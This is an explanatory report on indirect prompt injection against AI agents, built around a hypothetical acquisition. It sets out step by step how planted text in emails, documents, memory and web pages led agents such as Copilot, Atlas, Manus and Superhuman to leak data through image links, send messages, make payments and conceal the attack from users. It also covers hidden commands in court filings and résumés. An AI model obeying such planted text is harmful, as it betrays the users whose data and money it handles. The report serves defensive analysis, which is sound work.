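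Chang and colleagues found some evidence that these differences affect how well models resist. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted the attack in all 40 cases they took from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. They then rewrote the cases so that each attack concerned the user's own task, changed only the contents of an action or answer, and applied only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded. Because the rewriting changed all three properties at once, the test doesn't show which one mattered.

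### Attacks that persist or spread

The four questions cover one agent reading one piece of text. Some attacks continue after that, so a defender has to ask the questions again at each later step.

Many agents save notes about a user's preferences or past work and load them into later conversations. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document and asked whether the summary was helpful. Whether the user said yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction in its memory, where it could affect later conversations. At first, the channel was the document and the goal was an unauthorised write to memory. In later conversations, the channel was the memory.

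Once an agent has saved an injected instruction to memory, deleting the document it came from doesn't remove it. The agent may also load the instruction later as trusted guidance, even though it came from a stranger. Defences that restrict untrusted text won't recognise it if the system has no record of where a memory came from. The system could prevent this by storing each memory's source with it, or by asking the user before saving anything from an outside document.

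In a long deal, a false memory planted in an agent can cause harm months later. Suppose Harrow's agent reads an email in March and saves a note that a shareholder has confirmed new bank details. In June, another employee asks the agent to prepare the closing payments. A search of the June emails would find nothing wrong, because the false details arrived in March. Chu reports that MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends the agent queries, got malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time, although that figure doesn't measure how often the records later did harm.

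An attacker can also plant an instruction that takes effect only under a certain condition, whether or not the attack uses the agent's memory. Some defences test for injection by giving the agent a substitute task and watching what it does. If the planted instruction applies only when the user asks for a payment, and the substitute task doesn't involve one, the test will probably miss it.

Attacks can spread between agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. Harrow might use one agent to extract terms from contracts and another to write the issues list from those extracts. Text planted in a contract could get the first agent to report that the customer has no right to terminate. The second agent would then receive an ordinary sentence from a source that appears reliable. A filter between the two agents would find nothing suspicious, because the extract would contain the false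 claim but not the instruction that produced it.

In other cases the first agent might copy the instruction into its output, and the second agent might follow it. The official rules give other agents' messages no authority, but a developer can undo this by passing one agent's output to the next as if it were a user's request. Chu warns that one compromised agent could affect a whole network through such trust between agents. A safer design would treat an extract as no more reliable than the contract it came from and send the original passage with it.

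### How other classifications differ

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for language models. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines it as user prompts changing a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, and says the text can be invisible to people. SC Media reports that OWASP linked prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023. By 2025, OWASP distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection, and also covered retrieved documents and images.

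Direct injection arrives in the user's message, and indirect injection arrives through any other channel. A developer learns little about the form of an attack from this distinction, which also groups a poisoned memory with a web page. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition in August. According to Respan, a vendor, the new entry lists tool output, images, audio, stored memory and the model's intermediate reasoning as routes for an injection. Damianakis and Psounis note that the entry still has no category for attacks that imitate system formatting, which they found in three-quarters of the contest templates.

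*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 37 papers about attacks, first divides attacks by whether the attacker produced the text with hand-designed strategies or with an automated search for wording that works. It also considers channels, goals and visibility. The first division helps in judging how much skill and computing power an attack requires, but it is less helpful for deciding what to protect, because either method could produce text that makes an agent leak Harrow's price limit.

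Chu objects to classifying attacks by type, because a designer can't work out from the type where to put a defence. Chu's survey instead sorts attacks by how long they last and by which of seven layers of an agent system they target, such as memory or tools. The objection is fair when the type is the attack's form, because Harrow can't work out where to put a check from knowing that an attacker posed as the general counsel. The channel an attack comes through is more informative. If it was a poisoned memory, for example, Harrow could put a check in the code that saves and loads memories. Chu also found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, but Chang and colleagues later examined two, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo.

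### Harrow's three harms

Each harm could happen in several ways. These are plausible versions:

| | Missed clause | Leaked price limit | Redirected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Contract in the data room | Draft purchase agreement | Email, perhaps followed by stored memory |
| Visibility | In plain sight | Hidden | In plain sight |
| Form | False assertion | Forged authority | False assertion |
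| Goal | Biased answer | Exfiltration | Right action, wrong parameters |

Removing hidden text would help only with the leak in this version, and Brightwell's lawyers could get around it by making the text visible. Checking everything in the data room would miss the payment email. A filter that looks for commands might catch the request for the price limit, but it would miss the two false assertions because they contain no commands.

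Taking away the agent's access to the price limit would prevent the leak, whatever the injection's channel, visibility or form. It would not prevent the missed clause, because the agent can make that mistake just by reading contracts and writing a list. To catch it, Harrow would have to compare the list with the contracts. Harrow could check the payment by phoning the shareholder to confirm the account number, using a phone number it had before the email arrived.

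## How does injected text become a harmful action?

A planted paragraph does nothing while it sits in a file. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* makes this point about text in a database, which could stay there harmlessly forever if no agent read it and turned it into actions. To learn Harrow's price limit, an attacker has to complete a chain of six steps:

| Step | What must be true | What would break it |
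|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The attacker can put text where the agent can reach it | Keeping outside material away from the agent |
| Retrieval | The agent loads the text while working on a task | A search that leaves out outside material |
| Compliance | The text changes what the model does next | A model that resists, or a filter that removes the text first |
| Action | The user's permissions cover the harmful step | Narrower permissions, or a person who must approve the step |
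| Exit | Data or money can reach the attacker | No route out, or only routes the attacker can't use |
| Delay | Nobody notices until it is too late | A warning that arrives before the action |

Some attacks need fewer steps because no data has to leave the company. In Trend Micro's demonstration, the attack used the attacker's key to encrypt every customer's email address in a database table. This required only the ability to change the table.

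### EchoLeak: one email and no click

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files and chats. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and could write from any address, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

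Delivering the email was therefore easy, but Copilot was less certain to retrieve it. An assistant like Copilot fetches the passages that seem most relevant to a question, so an email about one subject might never come up. The researchers wrote a long email covering many routine office subjects, which made some part more likely to match whatever the employee asked. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. They did have to use Copilot, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in *EchoLeak* that employees do this at least occasionally in normal work.

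Microsoft's prompt injection classifier missed this email. Ravia notes that its instructions could easily pass for instructions to the employee, which makes such messages inherently hard to detect.

Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, but the attack needed only its ability to read the employee's documents and write an answer. The planted text got Copilot to choose the most sensitive information it had loaded and put that information into the web address of an image in the answer. A browser displays an image by requesting it from the server at its address, so the request delivered the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft restricted which links Copilot could show and which sites could supply images, but the researchers found gaps in both restrictions.

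The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image, with nothing to connect it to a stranger's message.

The attacker could get only what Copilot had loaded, which included the conversation so far and any files it had fetched. A question about holiday rules might expose very little. But if someone on Harrow's deal team asked about the Brightwell price, Copilot might load the valuation memo together with the attacker's email, and the attacker could get the memo without knowing beforehand that it existed.

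Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw against customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is the vendor's own account, but Microsoft runs the service and was better placed than its customers to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

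Aim Security's two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page notes that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting should have stopped the attack at retrieval, but it would make Copilot much less useful to Harrow, since a lot of the correspondence in an acquisition comes from outside.

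Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into concrete data theft from a production system, though researchers did it as a test. Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of those earlier attacks in Copilot itself, using a flaw found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. It also began with an email and collected data from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the data out. In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another one-click attack, using flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that it said let one click on a crafted link pull data from connected apps (The Hacker News, 2026).

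### Vincent AI: harm from an accurate answer

Injected text can sometimes lead to a harmful action without the model following the attacker's instructions. Vincent AI is a legal research assistant made by vLex, which says its customers include eight of the ten largest global law firms. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a flaw in Vincent AI, which the law firm Jones Walker dates to December 2025. The attacker needed a lawyer to upload a document, such as a study of case law found online, but didn't need access to vLex or the lawyer's firm.

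PromptArmor, a security company, hid a false witness statement in such a document. The statement quoted a piece of web page code. When the user asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, Vincent included the code, and the user's browser ran it as though it were part of vLex's own page. A fake vLex login screen then covered the conversation, and anything the lawyer typed into it went to the attacker's server.

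PromptArmor calls this a prompt injection, although Vincent was doing what its user had asked. A model trained to ignore instructions in documents might well have copied out the same quotation. The important mistake was in the software, which then treated the model's answer as code to run instead of text to display. Fixing how the software displays answers would protect the lawyer even if the model repeated all the hidden text.

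The login screen worked only if the lawyer typed a password. PromptArmor also got a script to run in the browser and display the user's session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. An attacker who stole these cookies might be able to act as the lawyer without a password. Because vLex stored the conversations, a script could run again each time someone opened the chat. PromptArmor did not claim to have taken over vLex's servers or reached other customers' data, and it named no real victim. vLex made changes in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before the report came out.

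PromptArmor also advised law firms to prohibit uploads from unverified sources on the internet. That is sensible for legal research but of little use in due diligence, where Harrow's lawyers have to upload whatever Brightwell gives them. They would do better to follow PromptArmor's other suggestion and restrict who sees a collection that contains untrusted documents, so that one bad file reaches fewer people.

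### What the agent is allowed to do

Once planted text influences an agent, the agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes tests of Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page got it to open the user's WhatsApp account and send a message to every contact. Atlas could do this without any flaw in WhatsApp because the user was already logged in.

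In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safety measures stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet, and Rufus did. Limiting what one agent can do may therefore achieve little if it can ask another agent to act. Harrow would have the same problem if it barred its document agent from sending payments but let that agent pass requests to a finance agent that could send them. Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections.

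Some permissions are less obvious than a logged-in account. Manus, a general-purpose agent, had a tool that could open part of its working computer to the internet without anyone's approval. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows planted text getting Manus to use that tool and then give the attacker the address and password. A user who asked Manus to read a web page might not have known that the tool existed.

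Two experiments with agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, show how much can still depend on the model. *Could Your AI Email Agent Be Tricked Into Handing Over AWS Keys* (Gupta, 2026) describes one in which Varonis connected an agent to Gmail and internal tools, then sent it phishing-style emails. Well-written messages were enough to get it to send passwords, access keys and a full export of customer records to an outside address.

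Irarrázaval (2026) got the opposite result in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. He invited the public to email his agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The agent received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the file, although it could send replies. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with short instructions never to reveal the file in response to an email.

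Irarrázaval's test was easier for the agent in some ways. After about 500 emails, the agent noted that the volume suggested a security exercise. At first he also had it read emails in batches, so obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. And it had no everyday reason to send anyone that file, whereas Harrow's agent has everyday reasons to write to people about price. Even so, the agent did not leak the file, although the model's refusal was close to being the only safeguard. That result counts against the idea that an agent with private data and a way to send it will inevitably leak.

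### Routes out

A leak also needs a route to the attacker, and a company may not recognise all the routes it has left open. Email is the obvious one. In a Zenity Labs demonstration, an agent forged by the attacker checked the victim's mailbox every five minutes for new instructions, carried them out through connected apps and emailed back the results.

An agent can leak data through links and images even if it has no permission to send anything. As in EchoLeak, the agent writes private data into a web address, and the data leaves when someone clicks the link or a browser loads the image. In a later demonstration by Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, ChatGPT searched a user's Google Drive for access keys and leaked them through an invisible image. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the attacker needed to know only the user's email address. The same page lists the problem as fixed and explains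 that the injection used in the demonstration no longer works, but it doesn't claim that every other injection would fail.

Attackers can also use an online form to collect stolen data. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial and legal, to the attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because Superhuman allowed images from the Google site that hosts such forms, and that site also stores data sent to it. Superhuman fixed the flaw, but any list of approved sites is safe only if no site on it will store or forward data for an attacker.

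Vendors can close some routes entirely. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying links after researchers found a leak of this kind. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. In a description that Willison quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that an injection in a file could still affect an answer's accuracy. So the setting might keep Harrow's price limit from leaking, but it would not stop an injection from causing a missed clause.

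*Agentic Email*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a stricter arrangement. One user gives an agent read-only access to email and no internet connection, and the agent saves its draft replies in a plain text file for a person to review. According to the article, this makes the agent far less capable. Some risk remains because the person still has to notice a bad draft before sending it.

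### Warnings that come too late

On 2 October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported on a newer test of Manus by security researchers at Salt Labs. The attacker only needed to email someone who had connected Manus to Gmail. In the first attempt, Manus told the user that the email contained a malicious instruction, but the researchers concluded that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction when a security mechanism interrupted it.

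The researchers then tried an email containing disguised code. Manus ran the code on a server while apparently trying to decode the email, and warned the user afterwards. The code was a harmless test. It showed that a stranger's email could run a program inside the agent's working environment, which is a serious failure, but the researchers did not demonstrate stealing any data. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and said the attack no longer works. TechRadar mentions no real victims.

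A late warning still has some value, because the user can disconnect the account and change passwords. That may be enough if the attacker only stole a password, which a company can replace within minutes, but it can't undo the harm if a rival has already learned a confidential figure.

In other attacks the user gets no warning. *Control at Stake* (2025) describes email agents that follow the attacker's instructions while also completing the user's request. A user who gets the summary they asked for has little reason to look further. The Next Web describes an experiment in which a single email got an agent to save the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory in more than half of cases, without telling the user.

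Company monitoring can miss a leak too. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. A planted email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might have left no trace in the user's browser or on the employer's computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims. If Harrow used a hosted agent like this, its own network records might not show a leak, and it would need the provider's logs.

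### When a person completes the chain

An agent that can't take outside actions itself can still mislead someone who can. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Bargury demonstrated that planted text could change the bank details Copilot reported to a user. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* describes how hidden text in an email could produce false answers, and Petri's *How Hackers Could Exploit Microsoft Copilot's Vulnerabilities for Cyberattacks* lists altered financial information among the results. The attacker needs to get a message into material that Copilot will search, but Copilot doesn't need access to payments because the employee makes the transfer.

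All five attacks Bargury presented used Copilot as Microsoft had designed it, by asking it to retrieve data from the user's own workspace (Fortune, 2024). The bank-details demonstration is not known to have led to theft from a real company. Whatever Microsoft changed in response, outside emails could still steer Copilot five months later, when Aim Security built EchoLeak.

Forcepoint, another security company, ran a similar test in 2026 on an email summariser. ThreatCluster's *AI Email Summarizers Vulnerable to Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that hidden instructions changed the summaries in every trial, and that the changes included inflated invoice amounts and wrong dates. The summariser used a model with no added protection, according to ReversingLabs, so the attack's perfect success rate is poor evidence about commercial products. The test is more useful for showing that the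 altered summaries gave readers no sign of tampering.

Restricting links, images and outgoing email would not have prevented either result. Taking payment software away from Harrow's agent would help less than it seems if an employee copied the account number from the agent's summary. Harrow would therefore still need to phone the shareholder.

### The leaked price limit, step by step

Suppose an attacker gets into the email thread between the two sides' lawyers and adds a hidden paragraph to the latest draft of the purchase agreement. In the paragraph, the attacker poses as Harrow's general counsel and asks for the highest price the board has approved.

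Delivering the injected text takes some effort here, but the agent will almost certainly retrieve it, because Harrow asks the agent to review each new draft. Unlike the EchoLeak researchers, the attacker doesn't have to guess what an employee will ask about. If the model complies, it looks for the board's limit and can use the deal team's permissions to open the valuation memo. It can then email the figure to an outside address, or put it into a link or image if the software allows those.

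Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. Say the agent always reads the draft, complies 5% of the time, can always open the memo and send the figure, and escapes notice 60% of the time. The chance of a leak from this draft is:

1 × 0.05 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.03

With up to $15 million at stake, that is an expected loss of up to $450,000. A model that complied half as often would reduce it to at most $225,000. If the agent couldn't access the price limit, the loss would fall to zero however often the model complied. But the limit may also appear in board minutes, negotiating notes, old emails or the agent's own memory, so removing one memo may not keep the agent from finding it.

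Restricting where the agent can send information is hard because Harrow has to keep writing to Brightwell. A rule that let the agent email only people already working on the deal would stop it from sending the figure to a stranger's address. The rule would not help if the attacker could read the thread, or if Brightwell's own lawyers had planted the paragraph. The agent could then put the figure in the reply that Harrow had asked it to write, and the rule would allow the email because all its recipients were working on the deal.

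A lawyer reviewing that reply before it went out would probably catch a sentence that gave the board's limit. An offer of $134 million would be harder to catch because it would look like a bargaining decision, and the lawyer might assume that someone on the deal team had made it. Harrow can withdraw the offer after Brightwell reads it, but Brightwell will still know roughly how high Harrow is willing to go.

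## Has this happened outside research?

People with something to gain have planted text for AI systems in court filings, job applications, academic papers and web pages. Planting the text is only an attempt. It succeeds if a model does what the writer wanted, and it causes a loss only if someone ends up worse off. There is much more evidence of attempts than of successes or losses:

| Kind of work | Attempts | Successes | Losses |
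|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Hidden commands in Brazilian and US filings | None in the two best-documented cases | None in those cases, apart from penalties for the people who hid the text |
| Hiring | Hidden text in about 1% of a large sample of résumés | Only in experiments | Unknown |
| Academic review | Hidden commands in preprints and accepted papers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Payments and the web | Pages that tell agents to pay or to trust a fake site | Some models gave way in a vendor's test | No reported victim |

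### Courts

On 12 May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding a command in the petition that opened their client's case. They had written, in white letters on a white background, that any AI system should contest the petition only superficially and leave its supporting documents unchallenged, whatever its other instructions. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, by Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of a state bar association, is the fullest account of the case.

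Bush and Gray say the target was Galileu, a tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions. But it is the defendant who contests a petition, so the wording fits a tool that the defendant's lawyers might use at least as well. Sagin thinks the command could have affected an AI tool used by the defendant, the defendant's lawyer or the court. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, also describes the command as an attempt to get a weak defence out of any AI tool in the case. This makes the case more relevant to acquisitions, because Harrow is in the position of the opposing lawyer rather than the judge when it reads Brightwell's contracts.

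The command achieved nothing. The defendant never filed a defence for an AI system to weaken. The council that oversees Brazil's judiciary (CNJ, 2026) cites a court announcement that Galileu, the court's own tool, detected the command, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text. Sagin credits the discovery to the judge, who changed the font colour to reveal the words. He adds that, judging by public documents, Brazilian courts' systems generally don't filter out hidden text. Both accounts could be true if the judge looked at the petition after an alert. But the announcement came from a court that uses Galileu, and one success against plain white text is little evidence of how the tool would handle harder cases.

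More Brazilian cases soon came to light. By 21 May, a civil court in São Paulo had ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition, according to the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026). CNJ reports that the Superior Court of Justice found such petitions in its own files and began cataloguing them for possible penalties. In June, Rondônia's state bar association suspended a lawyer as a precaution while it investigated alleged hidden commands, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). Courts may have started looking for hidden text after the publicity in May, so this cluster doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers had started hiding more of it.

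The Connecticut Superior Court decided the American case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, on 6 August 2026. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe it as apparently the first US decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, had put instructions in tiny white text in his filings for any AI system reviewing them to agree with him and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake. Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text after noticing unusual white space while reading the filings on paper.

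*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. Elliott hid text again after the court had warned him not to, and once more on the morning of his hearing, with a joking greeting. He said he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. The judge didn't believe him. The hidden text didn't affect any ruling, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The case is therefore evidence that someone attempted prompt injection, but it doesn't show how a model would have responded.

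Known court cases are probably unrepresentative of the methods people use. White text is easy to prove once someone finds it, and judges publish their decisions. If a lawyer wrote a misleading sentence in ordinary black type for the other side's AI, it would probably look like normal advocacy.

Companies that sell legal AI also have a reason to emphasise hidden text. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* uses the Connecticut case to argue for its product CoCounsel, which the company says reads only the visible words on a page. Reading only those words could well have kept Elliott's text away from the model, but it would not help against an instruction written in a visible sentence.

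### Hiring

The data on job applications is much better, because recruitment software collects many résumés in similar formats. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment-software company hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several companies' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

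Their detector first uses fixed rules to find text that a person would struggle to see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the page. GPT-5 then reads only those passages and judges whether the applicant was trying to manipulate screening software or had left the text there by accident, perhaps from a template. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés in total, 1.19% of the first group and 0.91% of the second.

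The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that about 86% of the detector's flags were correct. If that holds for the whole collection, roughly 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%, contained deliberately hidden text. Zhang and colleagues still call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both cleared. But even if 3% of all the cleared résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of including none. So the true rate could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

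Few of these applicants gave the software a command. In both groups, more than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden professional content, such as a list of skills or invented experience. The percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as prompt injection, whereas Mintz counts only commands. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so the study partly measured an older trick for fooling keyword searches.

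Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason applicants prefer hidden content to commands. Screening software typically sorts a résumé into fields, such as skills and education, and often compares them with the job's requirements. An invented skill fits into a field, while a command may not. Contract-review tools such as LEXI, which applies a fixed set of questions to each document, may work similarly. If so, someone trying to hide Brightwell's change-of-control clause might do better with a false statement about the contract than with an order to ignore the clause.

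In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but applicants may also have moved to methods the detector misses. The estimated number of flagged résumés in the job-matching product kept growing because applications grew faster than the rate fell. Mintz is therefore right that the number is growing, although the rate has recently fallen.

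None of this shows whether hidden text got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) found in controlled experiments that hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many applicants did the same. That limit wouldn't protect Harrow, because a supplier who hides a price rise isn't competing for a ranking.

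HireEZ has a commercial interest in these findings, since it supplied the résumés and uses both detectors in its own systems. But the paper includes the detectors' error rates, so its figures are easier to judge than a vendor's percentage published without them.

### Academic review

Some researchers have hidden commands in their papers to get praise from any reviewer who uses a language model. Murray notes that the organisers of ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, found hidden prompts in papers they had originally accepted. He also found them in preprints, including one that appeared to be under review at the time, and told the editors.

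ICML accepted these papers, but that doesn't show that the hidden text worked. The reviewers might not have used AI, the model might have ignored the command, or the papers might have been good enough anyway. To find out, someone would need to have the same model review each paper with and without the hidden text.

People also hide text to detect AI use, not just to cheat. Besides the paper whose author set a trap for reviewers using AI, Murray found a web page with a hidden command that would let its author know when an AI system had read it. Brightwell's lawyers could do something similar if the confidentiality agreement bars Harrow from putting documents into outside AI tools. They might hide a harmless request for an unusual phrase in a document, then look for that phrase in Harrow's questions. Harrow should check the instructions in any hidden text before accusing Brightwell of fraud.

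### Payments and the open web

Criminals have also built web pages aimed at AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines to rank their pages higher, so agents were more likely to find them. They put instructions off-screen or in metadata, descriptive information that software reads but visitors don't normally see.

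One campaign used a page that posed as documentation for a software library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. The key was worthless, and the site was also meant to cheat human developers. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first.

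Zscaler then ran its own agent on these pages with 26 models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when the agent had no trusted reference for the real site, but no model misjudged the fake when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

The pages were real, but the payments happened in Zscaler's test environment. Mascellino mentions no actual victims and no money collected by the criminals. The result of four out of 26 does not mean that an agent has a 15% chance of paying, because Zscaler chose the models and built the agent. Zscaler also sells security products, so it gains from concern about such attacks. Its evidence that the pages existed is stronger than its evidence about how much risk they pose, because the risk depends on which agents visited them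 and what those agents could buy.

A $3 payment might escape attention at a company that lets its agents make small purchases without asking, so this scam could be profitable if it worked often. Harrow's closing payment is a very different target because it is large and several people will look at it. The DeBank result is more useful to Harrow because an agent with only the attacker's version of the facts may have no good way to reject it. That is another reason for Harrow to check new bank details against its older records.

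Attackers may soon need less skill to attempt indirect prompt injection. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are developing tools for using it against AI agents. Developing these tools shows an intention to attack, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen anything with them.

### Penalties for planting text

Courts can punish an attempted prompt injection even if it fails. The judge in Parauapebas held that the lawyers committed the offence when they filed the petition, whether or not any AI system obeyed the injected instructions. Brazilian law allowed a fine of up to 20% of the claim's value. The judge set it at 10%, about R$84,250 ($16,500), and made the two lawyers jointly liable for it. The judge also reported them to the bar association and the court's disciplinary office.

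Brazil's procedural code normally leaves disciplining lawyers to the bar. Sagin explains that the judge made an exception because the rule is meant to protect lawyers representing a client, and sabotaging the court is not part of that work. The client paid nothing because he could not be expected to know what his lawyers had hidden in the file.

Criminal charges are possible but less certain. Sagin notes that some Brazilian legal scholars would apply the crime of procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years in prison, though others disagree. In an advisory note, CIJMG (2026), an expert body of the Minas Gerais courts, also describes hidden prompts as intentional and a form of procedural fraud. That offence concerns deception during legal proceedings, so it may not cover a private company sale.

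In Connecticut, Judge Spader had no rule written for this situation. The state's courts had recently adopted a rule requiring people to verify what AI produces for their filings, but it didn't cover Elliott's attempt to corrupt what somebody else's AI would read. The judge relied instead on general duties of good faith and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer.

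Elliott's penalty was mild. He lost permission to file electronically, but he can continue his case by filing on paper, where white text can't reach anyone's software. A lawyer might face a harsher penalty. Bush and Gray list several professional rules that hidden text in a US filing could break, including the duties of candour towards the court and fairness to the other side.

When prompt injection happens outside court proceedings, the injured party would usually have to sue. Bush and Gray mention fraud, unfair competition, unauthorised computer access and theft of trade secrets as possible claims, and discuss trade secrets in most detail. US federal law protects business information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law forbids obtaining it by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. No court has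 definitively decided whether prompt injection is an improper means.

The closest case involved direct injection. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, accused the company Doximity of using carefully chosen questions to extract the service's confidential instructions. Doximity replied that the instructions could not be secret if, as OpenEvidence had alleged, anyone could easily get them by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped the trade-secret claim and relied on other claims, including unauthorised access. The dispute is on hold while the companies try mediation.

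Bush and Gray think earlier decisions favour treating prompt injection as improper. In a 1970 case, for example, an appeals court ruled against people who had photographed an unfinished chemical plant from the air, even though they had not trespassed. The court asked whether their conduct fell below accepted standards of commercial morality. A defendant could argue that questioning a public AI service is reverse engineering, which the law allows. That defence seems much weaker for someone who plants text in a contract so that a private agent will leak a secret.

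### How might a court treat planted text in Harrow's deal?

There is no documented case from an acquisition, so the legal answer depends on how well older law fits. The redirected payment raises the fewest new questions, because a thief who sends false bank details commits fraud whether a person or an agent reads the email. It is harder to find the thief or decide which innocent party must bear the loss.

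The leaked price limit would support a stronger trade-secret claim than OpenEvidence's instructions did, because the public could not get it by asking. If the attacker had posed as Harrow's general counsel, Harrow could also point to a clear misrepresentation. But Harrow would still have to show that it took reasonable steps to protect the limit. The defendant would ask why Harrow let an agent that reads outsiders' documents open the valuation memo and send email.

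The missed clause is the hardest of the three. To prove fraud, a buyer generally has to show that someone knowingly made a false statement, that the buyer relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Suppose Brightwell had hidden an order telling AI systems to skip the change-of-control clause. Harrow could probably prove bad intent, since Judge Spader treated Elliott's decision to hide his instructions as evidence of a malicious purpose. But an order isn't obviously a false statement, and Harrow's lawyers would not have seen it. Neither court case settled whether a company relies on words that only its AI agent has read.

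The difficulties are reversed when the injection is a visible sentence falsely stating that a separate agreement covers change of control. People could read the false statement, but Brightwell could call it a junior lawyer's drafting mistake. In both versions, Brightwell would also argue that it disclosed the real clause and that Harrow should have read the contract. Harrow might then have a complaint against its own law firm. Bush and Gray warn that lawyers who use AI for document review without safeguards against injection may breach their duties of competence and supervision.

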